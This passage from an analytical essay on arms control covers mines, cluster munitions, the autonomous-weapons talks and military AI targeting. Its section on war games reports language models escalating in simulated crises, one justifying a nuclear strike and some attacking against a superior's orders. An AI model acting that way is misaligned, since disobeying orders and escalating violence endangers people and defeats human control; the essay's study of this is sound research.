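The treaties have still affected countries outside them. According to Uppsala University, the Oslo treaty means that any state that uses cluster munitions harms its reputation. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But this pressure did not prevent their use in Ukraine, the largest war since. Russia has fired cluster munitions into Ukrainian cities since 2022, and in that year the weapons killed or injured more than 900 people in the country. Ukraine has used them too, and the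 United States began supplying it with more in July 2023, although Britain, Canada and Spain voiced unease. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members of the treaty.

### Mines after Ottawa

For about fifteen years the Ottawa treaty looked like a clear success. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and hardly any governments still used mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The end of several wars also contributed to that decline, and nobody can say exactly how much of it the treaty caused.

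Casualties have since risen again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), 84 percent were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country, because both its army and the rebels lay mines. Syria had 1,602, many of them people returning home after Assad fell. Neither country belongs to the treaty.

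Common Dreams, citing the campaign's records, reports 47,904 known deaths from mines and other explosive remnants between 1999 and 2024. That exceeds many estimates of the death toll of the Blitz, but the deaths were spread over 26 years and dozens of conflicts. Landmines did not meet the threshold for a catastrophe, which is tens of thousands killed within a major war, although they were catastrophic for whole regions of Cambodia and Angola.

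Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine is a member, but in July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. Human Rights Watch (2025) explains that the treaty does not let members suspend its prohibitions during armed conflict. Ukraine now makes and uses antipersonnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

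Five countries near Russia left the Ottawa treaty altogether. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Lebanon, however, joined the Ottawa treaty during a conflict, and 162 states remain bound by it.

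The United States has moved in the same direction. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mines in 2025, and that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa treaty does not cover antivehicle mines.

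The governments that left the treaty still knew what mines do to civilians, but they had changed their minds about the military value of mines. In the 1990s few European officers expected to defend a long land border against an invasion. Then, in 2023, every general staff in the region watched deep Russian minefields help to stop a Ukrainian offensive. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable. But the withdrawals show how much the ban depended on a judgement about military value that a single war could overturn.

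The mine ban is therefore a mixed case. States agreed to it without a great war, and most members have complied with it for more than 25 years. But Ukraine broke it in the first war in which a member fought a great power for its survival. The cluster munitions treaty has not had an equally hard test, because neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined it.

### Can campaigners create the shock in advance?

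Scholars writing in International Affairs in 2025 studied explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers to see how much a rule's timing matters. They argue that states weigh a weapon's expected usefulness against the moral objections to it. Campaigners usually strengthen those objections through shock, the outrage people feel when they see a weapon's victims. An unused weapon has no victims, which is why Mahan could tell the Hague conference in 1899 that nobody knew whether gas shells were cruel. The scholars argue that campaigners can still create shock by analogy, linking the new weapon to one that people already abhor. Their best example is the ICRC's brochure, which used the blinded soldiers of 1918 to make people picture an injury that no laser had yet inflicted on a battlefield.

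The analogy probably helped, but the order of events suggests that it was not decisive. In August 1994, a month before the brochure appeared, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting already supported a ban. The United States reversed its position a year later, after the Human Rights Watch report and the letters from Congress. Doswald-Beck largely credits the lasers that went on sale in 1995 with ending the general indifference. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, argued similarly in a 2019 post for the ICRC that the best moment to regulate a weapon is when it becomes viable. By then officials believe the weapon can work, but armies do not yet depend on it.

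World War I also played some part in the laser ban, because the ICRC used the image of people blinded by gas as an analogy. But states still acted before lasers had done any comparable harm.

The scholars' second argument is that early rules are useful even when they fail, because later negotiators reuse them. The balloon ban of 1899 lapsed, and air forces ignored the principles behind it in both world wars. But the League of Nations relied on the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned bombing in the 1930s, a Tokyo court cited them in a 1963 case about Hiroshima, and states agreed to binding rules in 1977. On this view, diplomats should judge an early rule both by whether it restrains the weapon and by what others later build on it.

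This risks making failure impossible to show. A rule that works counts as a success for early action, while one that collapses may still succeed in fifty or eighty years. The "sufficient" version of the catastrophe-first claim has the same weakness. The scholars add to the problem by picking three weapons that states did eventually regulate. Russia also proposed in 1899 to stop the introduction of new rifles and more powerful explosives, but the delegates refused, and neither idea led to a later treaty.

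We can test the argument by requiring its defenders to show how an early rule changed a later one. They can do this for bullets, since the chairman in 1899 used the wording of the 1868 declaration against Britain, which found it hard to answer. They can also do it for gas, since Elihu Root cited the Hague declaration when he drafted the 1922 ban. The link is much weaker for bombing, because World War II and laser-guided bombs are enough to explain most of the 1977 rules. Early rules can also do harm, as when the wording of the gas declaration gave Germany an excuse for its gas attack at Ypres.

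The scholars also claim that states rarely deregulate a weapon. They published this in the year that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty, so the withdrawals are a fair test of the claim. All five countries that left, including Finland and Poland, still belong to the revised mine protocol of 1996, which campaigners had dismissed as feeble. It requires them to make their antipersonnel mines detectable, to fence and guard minefields unless the mines destroy themselves, and to clear them when the fighting ends. If Poland and Finland follow those rules in a war, that will be good evidence that a weak rule can still limit what states do after they abandon a strong one. If the two countries ignore the rules, that will count heavily against the theory.

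## AI weapons: what is in use and what states have agreed

States have held talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention that produced the 1995 laser protocol. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to work on a text for two more years and left open whether it would be binding. Armies in Ukraine and elsewhere already use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, and several militaries have software that proposes targets to officers.

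### Who chooses the target

Military planners divide an attack into steps: find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, strike it and assess the damage. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, explains that many weapons already perform some of these steps without human control; for example, a drone may fly itself from one waypoint to the next. An autonomous weapon performs all of them, and the dispute is mainly about letting it select and strike targets. A person launches the weapon and may specify the kind of target, but nobody approves the particular one it strikes.

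| | Who selects the target | Who decides to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown drone | The pilot | The pilot |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | The pilot, before the drone steers itself in |
| Target-proposing software | The software suggests, an officer approves | The officer |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, within limits people have set | The weapon |

Some autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source. The American Phalanx gun can fire at missiles approaching a ship without waiting for its crew, who would often be too slow. Early in the talks, some governments called such defences "automatic" to keep them out of the debate.

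In Ukraine, the main reason for making drones autonomous is jamming. A small attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, cheap software steers the drone into a target the pilot has chosen on the screen, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

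Other drones can apparently choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had been used on a small scale to attack without human oversight. Russia's Lancet, which waits over the battlefield and crashes into its target, reportedly has a similar ability, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). UN investigators wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu drones able to attack without a link to an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but did not establish whether the drones were operating autonomously at the time.

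That uncertainty affects nearly all the evidence, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the strike. Observers attribute a few deaths, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, to autonomous weapons, but the true number could be higher. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems from public information for 2019–2024. They mark 15, from seven countries, as deployed: six in the air, three on land, two at sea and four for command. But the list includes command software and armed drones that people usually fly, so it is a better guide to the spread of military AI than to the number of autonomous weapons.

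Experts and campaigners also disagree about how common autonomous weapons are. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes their use as already widespread. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who think the weapons have carried out strikes independently in only a few cases. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each side counts, since the ICRC's broad definition includes older systems such as air defences.

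### AI advice to commanders

Software that proposes targets but cannot fire has probably influenced far more attacks than autonomous weapons have. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, that they knew that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

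If the officers' account is right, a human approved every strike but often contributed very little to the decision. A treaty that requires human approval would not change this unless it also said how much time and information the human must have.

Militaries value AI for its speed. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using software from the Pentagon's Project Maven, could match the targeting work of a staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A team that small can approve many more targets than it can investigate. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, cites reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Gaza and Iran, where an American strike hit a school in Minab in 2026.

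Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that regulators should treat the two kinds of system together. Both can fail in the same way, for example when a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests misidentifies them in a desert. They would require extra oversight for any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This test is sensible for an army's own safety checks, but it would be hard to put into a treaty because it could cover most of the systems in a modern headquarters.

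### The talks, 2013–2026

Members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. They met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which the German government called a "politically binding regulation" and campaigners considered vague. The 2021 review conference did not open treaty negotiations, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported, and the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

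In 2023 the members gave the experts the more specific task of writing the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The experts met for thirty days over three years. Their December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provisionally described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

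The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to CCW members the following week. His speech and the replies are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript. The states agreed on a description of the weapons, the need for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do.

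To reach this consensus, they deleted parts of the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the final text no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable. All three points had been in every earlier version. Panama regretted that the text lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement.

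Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on autonomous weapons every autumn. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution that mainly asked for governments' views, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, almost as many states (163) supported a much stronger request, a resolution that called for negotiations.

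The opposition had changed more. Russia and Belarus voted no both times, but the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. Israel and North Korea, which had abstained in 2023, also voted against the 2026 resolution, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) shows. India dropped its opposition, though it told the CCW meeting in September that it wanted further deliberation and did not want new technology stigmatized.

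### The November conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early on the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop". The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. According to Anews, they will recommend its legal form in 2028, and it may or may not be a binding protocol.

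Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that "an opportunity has been missed". Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of putting off the problem for two more years.

Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts could previously write only elements of an instrument and can now write the instrument itself. But they will still work by consensus, so the same states can remove whatever they dislike. The most likely result in 2028 is a text that the United States and Russia can accept, and neither has shown any interest in a binding one. The conference probably didn't have much of an opportunity to miss either, because with three states opposed, the CCW could not have opened treaty negotiations in November, however well the other delegations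 had argued.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over cluster munitions in the Oslo process, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. Supporters are divided about this. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW. Singapore said a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

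For now, autonomous weapons belong in the lower right of the table, which fits all three versions of the catastrophe-first claim.

### What the leading powers have accepted

The United States and China have agreed on one limit. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No catastrophe involving AI prompted them to do so. But they gave up little, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the promise came with no means of verification.

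It also covers only the final decision. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe an American plan to link sensors and headquarters across all the armed forces, with AI organising and analysing the information. The plan includes connecting nuclear command and communications to this network. A president could then make the decision personally, but would be relying on information that AI had organised and analysed.

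In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The three Western states had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to the resolution's wider scope, or to other states setting the terms, more than to the principle.

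American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Kritski and Almeida see the rivals' discussion of how to manage an AI crisis as a sign of how seriously both now take the danger, but they add that neither is prepared to slow down. In February 2026, both governments had declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

A Pentagon directive from 2012, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It permits them but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

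The Pentagon defended that freedom in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials said they planned neither, but they would not let a supplier restrict lawful uses. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. At the UN, the U.S. government has called the CCW's expert group the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the U.S. delegate praised the group's progress on human judgement and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they follow the law.

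### The case against a treaty now

Russia argues that the laws of war, such as the 1977 rules protecting civilians, already cover every weapon. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could make the law easier to obey, and that each state should decide how to control its own.

Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies, but Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret it differently. The ICRC adds that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge in advance whether the attack is lawful. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. There is also a precedent from 1995, when states found it useful to say that the existing rule against unnecessary suffering ruled out blinding people with lasers.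 Russia is right that there is no legal vacuum, but that does not show that the law is clear enough.

The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons used to be a stronger objection to controlling them. Critics of the American definition said it was broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Other proposals were very narrow. One required a weapon to expand its own abilities beyond human expectations, which would have excluded almost everything in use. Sauer argues that searching for a definition was a mistake, because almost any weapon can be given autonomous functions. He would instead have states accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over force. The objection has been much weaker since September 2026, because every CCW member, including the United States and Russia, has agreed on a description of the weapons. They have not agreed on the harder question of how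 much control is enough.

Inspectors cannot count software. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change an inspector would see. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control, largely agree that AI is hard to inspect. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do.

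This is a strong argument against limits on owning AI but a weaker one against limits on using it. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors either, yet the great powers did not gas each other's soldiers in World War II. But anyone could recognise a gas attack, while victims of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person chose them as targets. Reliable records of each attack might help investigators, so Brazil had reason to regret losing the passage on traceability.

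Dodge and Hochberg's last argument is that rivals would cheat. They think China favours AI arms control because American courts and companies would obey an agreement while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and because China is behind and would gain from a slowdown. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They would rather the United States deny its adversaries advanced chips.

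The Soviet germ programme is good evidence for their fear of cheating. Their account of China's motives fits autonomous weapons less well, since China has hardly pressed for a treaty on them. It abstained in the 2023 vote, and in September 2026 it asked only for a next step that everyone could accept. How much a state would lose if another cheated also depends on the rule. If a treaty required a person to select each target, armies could keep terminal guidance, which has been valuable in Ukraine. They would give up weapons that find and select targets on their own beyond radio range, and swarms too large for operators to approve each target. Nobody knows yet how valuable those weapons will be, and governments that expect them to decide the next war have a strong reason to refuse such a treaty.

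### Could machines repeat July 1914?

Kissinger worried that autonomous weapons might start a war by themselves, much as mobilisation timetables hurried governments into war in July 1914. For that to happen, a weapon would need permission to fire in peacetime and would have to misinterpret its sensor data. The other side's weapons would also have to respond automatically, and the exchange would have to do so much damage before anyone stopped it that leaders felt unable to back down.

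Each of these steps is plausible. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. In Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had only moments to check the computer's output. In finance, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by more than 5 percent in a few minutes on 6 May 2010. The fall ended after an exchange automatically paused trading in one key market for five seconds, but rival armies have no similar institution that could pause them both.

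So far there is no public record of two sides' autonomous weapons starting a fight by reacting to each other. Ukraine is a poor test because the two armies were already at war when they introduced these drones. A war that begins entirely at machine speed seems unlikely as long as people decide when forces may open fire, and leaders would usually have time to talk after a skirmish between drones.

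The better comparison with 1914 is a crisis in which leaders make the decisions but believe it is too dangerous to wait, as Germany's generals believed once Russia began to mobilise. If AI lets an army find and strike its enemy's missiles or headquarters within minutes, the enemy may have to choose between attacking early and letting its own systems respond without human approval. Commanders may also discover, as the Kaiser did on 1 August, that their staff has prepared only one plan.

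### War games with language models

In a 2024 experiment summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how AI models behave in such crises. Eight copies of the same language model each led an imaginary country for fourteen simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, including trade deals, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers repeated this with five models and three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

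All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No sensible army would choose that version as an adviser, so its results are better evidence of the value of safety training than of how systems in use behave.

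The concern remains with newer models. Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with twelve models in 2025 and found that some launched catastrophic attacks without being told to, and even against a superior's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered or met the other side's demands. One of them, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

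The deadline result is the most interesting for the comparison with 1914, but it comes from one model in a small number of games. The scenarios also invite escalation, because the researchers made nuclear weapons an option and built the game around a confrontation. Models have learned that fictional crises tend to end dramatically, and nobody dies if they launch a nuclear strike in a game. Rivera's team had no human players for comparison, so its results cannot show that officers would have done better. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use force. A more useful experiment would give officers a model's advice under time pressure and measure how often they reject it when it is wrong.

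## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table shows which of the four steps of control each historical rule reached: agreement, obedience in war, verification and survival over time. Military value means how useful governments thought the weapon was when they agreed to the rule. Verification includes satellites and spies as well as inspectors.

| Rule | Deaths from the weapon beforehand | Years from first major use to rule | Steps reached | Military value | States needed | Ease of checking |
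|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Very few | Rule came first | Agreed, partly obeyed | Low | European powers | Fairly easy |
| Gas shells, 1899 | None | Rule came 16 years earlier | Agreed | Unknown | All great powers | Easy |
| Warships, 1922 | About 8,600 at Jutland | 6 | Agreed, verified | High, but very costly | 3 to 5 | Easy |
| Use of gas, 1925 | About 90,000 | 10 | Agreed, mostly obeyed, lasted | Low | All great powers | Easy |
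| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 | Probably tens of thousands | 15 | Agreed | Very high | All naval powers | Fairly easy |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | 110,000–210,000 in 1945, very few from tests | 18 | Agreed, verified, lasted | Low, since tests could move underground | 3 | Easy |
| Nuclear missiles and missile defences, 1972 | 110,000–210,000 | 27 | Agreed, verified | Very high | 2 | Easy by satellite |
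| Germ weapons, 1972 | Disputed and little known | 32 | Agreed, obeyed in war, lasted | Low | Nearly all | Very hard |
| Bombing of civilians, 1977 | Hundreds of thousands | 62 | Agreed, unevenly obeyed | High | All air powers | Hard, because it depends on intention |
| Possession of gas, 1993 | About 90,000 in World War I, thousands since | 78 | All four, with violations | Low | Nearly all | Hard without inspectors |
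| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | No major use | Agreed, obeyed so far, lasted | Low | A few producers | Fairly hard |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Tens of thousands, over decades | About 55 | Agreed, mostly obeyed | Moderate, higher since 2023 | Most armies | Moderate |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Many thousands, over decades | 44 | Agreed, obeyed by members | Moderate | Most armies | Fairly easy |

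Death tolls explain little about which rules states kept. Submarines and gas each killed tens of thousands of people in World War I, but states kept the rule on gas and broke the one on submarines. The delays before states controlled a weapon also vary widely, and greater harm did not shorten them.

Military value fits the results much better. Every rule that lasted covered something governments did not badly want when they agreed to give it up. This reasoning could be circular, because people can easily call a weapon useless once states have abandoned it. The US Army, for example, thought blinding lasers looked useful until the Pentagon renounced them. But the pattern is too regular for hindsight to explain all of it.

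States twice agreed to serious limits on weapons they valued highly, on warships in 1922 and on missiles in 1972. Both times, only a few countries had to agree, and each could count the others' ships or silos from outside. Neither set of limits lasted once states faced different rivals.

A great war can change governments' opinion of a weapon as much as the public's. Navies' experience with submarines in World War I doomed the submarine rules, while armies' experience with gas helped the gas ban.

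### Counting the rules since 1868

Famous cases like these can mislead. Scharre and Lamberth compiled a longer list of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and rated the success of nearly all of them. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained states' behavior, even without a signed agreement.

Of the 44 attempts, 37 date from 1868 or later. Five of those cover weapons in general: the rule against superfluous injury, the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, the 1991 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and an agreement on conventional arms exports. That leaves 32 rules on particular weapons.

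The sorting rule is whether the weapon had killed tens of thousands of people within a major war before states adopted the rule. Where Scharre and Lamberth give several dates for one entry, the latest counts. Twelve rules came after such harm:

- the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1985 agreement to control exports useful for chemical and germ weapons;
- the proposed ban on submarines and the rules on how to use them;
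- six sets of nuclear agreements, on tests, space, the seabed, nuclear-free zones, the spread of weapons, and the size of the American and Soviet arsenals;
- the 1980 limits on incendiary weapons.

The other 20 cover explosive bullets, expanding bullets, gas shells, poison, bombs dropped from balloons, the bombing of undefended cities, saw-toothed bayonets, warships, missile defences, germ weapons, changing the environment as a method of war, anti-satellite weapons, neutron bombs, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines (two rules), missiles (two rules), blinding lasers and cluster munitions.

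Scharre and Lamberth published their ratings in October 2022, and three are now out of date. They rated the American and Russian nuclear limits successful, but New START has since expired. They rated the mine and cluster munitions treaties generally successful, but members near Russia have since left one or both treaties, and both sides in Ukraine have used the weapons. All three rules now look like partial successes, a category that also includes rules rated "mixed", "short lived" or "collapsed".

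| | Rules | Success | Partial or temporary success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After large-scale harm, 2022 ratings | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| After large-scale harm, updated | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| No such harm beforehand, 2022 ratings | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| No such harm beforehand, updated | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

On the updated ratings, 67 percent of the rules that followed large-scale harm succeeded, compared with 45 percent of the rest. This seems to support the "likelier" version of the catastrophe-first claim. But several entries could reasonably go in either group, and moving them changes the result:

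| Change to the sorting | Success after large-scale harm | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Count harm spread over decades, from mines and cluster munitions | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Date the submarine rules from 1899 and 1907, before submarines had done much harm | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Treat nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed as new weapons | 6 of 10 (60%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
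| Count missiles as harmful, because German ones killed thousands in 1944–45 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Count warships as harmful, because their treaty followed a great war | 8 of 13 (62%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Accept the high estimates of deaths from Japan's germ attacks | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |

A more serious problem is that the twelve rules involve only four main weapons: gas, submarines, nuclear weapons and incendiaries. All eight successes concern gas or nuclear weapons, and diplomats who had agreed one nuclear treaty found the next one easier. If we count weapons instead of rules, states controlled two of the four that had done large-scale harm and nine of the 17 that had not, or about half in each group.

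The count gives the "likelier" version very little support. The best evidence for that version is still the history of one weapon, gas, where the 1899 rule failed and the 1925 rule mostly held.

The count is much stronger evidence against the claim that catastrophe is necessary, because nine rules succeeded without one. But most of the nine cover things that armies hardly wanted. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article by Lamberth and Scharre, lists the early rules that have worked, including bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on military bases on the moon, which no state had. Like the laser ban, such rules don't show whether states would accept limits on a weapon that generals expect will win wars.

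### Weapons missing from the list

The list also omits weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban. Artillery killed more soldiers in World War I than any other weapon, but no treaty has ever prohibited artillery or machine guns, and neither has its own entry in the list. Adding such weapons would lower the success rate after large-scale harm, perhaps by a lot.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) avoids some of this problem because it covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, including ones that states never managed to limit. Vaynman and Volpe asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each technology. A treaty needs close inspection if the two uses look alike, and if the technology is widespread, inspectors will see much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

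Vaynman and Volpe found a "dead zone" where both problems occur and states almost never reach agreements. It includes drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement there is the 1972 ban on germ weapons, which has no inspectors. Military nuclear technology is also hard to tell apart from civilian nuclear technology, but it is kept in a few isolated plants, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

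The two studies also disagree about what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as a success because the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying them even though no treaty required it. Vaynman and Volpe count them as a failure because three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced nothing. Both descriptions are accurate. A tacit limit can restrain rivals for years, but it gives them no agreed text to cite when one of them changes its mind.

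### Lists of what makes a ban work

Watts compared past rules and identified six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

- effectiveness, meaning that it reaches targets other weapons cannot or wins wars outright;
- novelty;
- deployment, or how far armies have already built it into their forces;
- medical compatibility, or whether field hospitals can treat the wounds;
- disruptiveness, meaning a threat to whoever is currently strongest;
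- notoriety with the public.

He thinks a weapon's effectiveness matters most in whether states control it. Incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, but they reach soldiers inside bunkers, and states have only restricted where armies may use them. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which are hard for surgeons to find and add almost nothing on the battlefield. Attempts to control disruptive weapons nearly always fail. A church council banned the crossbow in 1139, probably because a peasant could kill a knight with it, but it was in widespread use within decades.

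*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) lists eight traits of successful bans, several of which are also among the twelve conditions Crootof applied to blinding lasers. The eight are an ineffective weapon, an available substitute, a clear and narrow text, public pressure, unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, an earlier rule on something similar, and enough commitment from states. She admits that unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects do little by themselves to bring about a ban, since campaigners allege them of almost every weapon. The last trait is close to a restatement of the result, because a ban that the relevant states are committed to has already mostly succeeded.

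Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two questions. One is whether states want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible people think it is. The other is whether a limit can work. For that, the limit must be clear, forces must be able to comply with it, and states need a way to check on each other. It also helps if few countries are involved. This is the most useful of the three schemes because it separates a weapon nobody will give up from one that states would give up if they could trust each other.

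None of these authors lists an earlier catastrophe as a condition for successful arms control. Catastrophe matters in their explanations only because it can make the public see a weapon as notorious or horrible. Scharre and Lamberth point out that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them, which is the strongest reason in these explanations to expect control to come late. But a catastrophe also shows whether the weapon works, and all of these authors give its effectiveness at least as much weight as public opinion.

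Fear of retaliation matters too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." Retaliation can restrain states even without a treaty. In World War I, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they found carrying it.

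### Why states rarely accept inspectors

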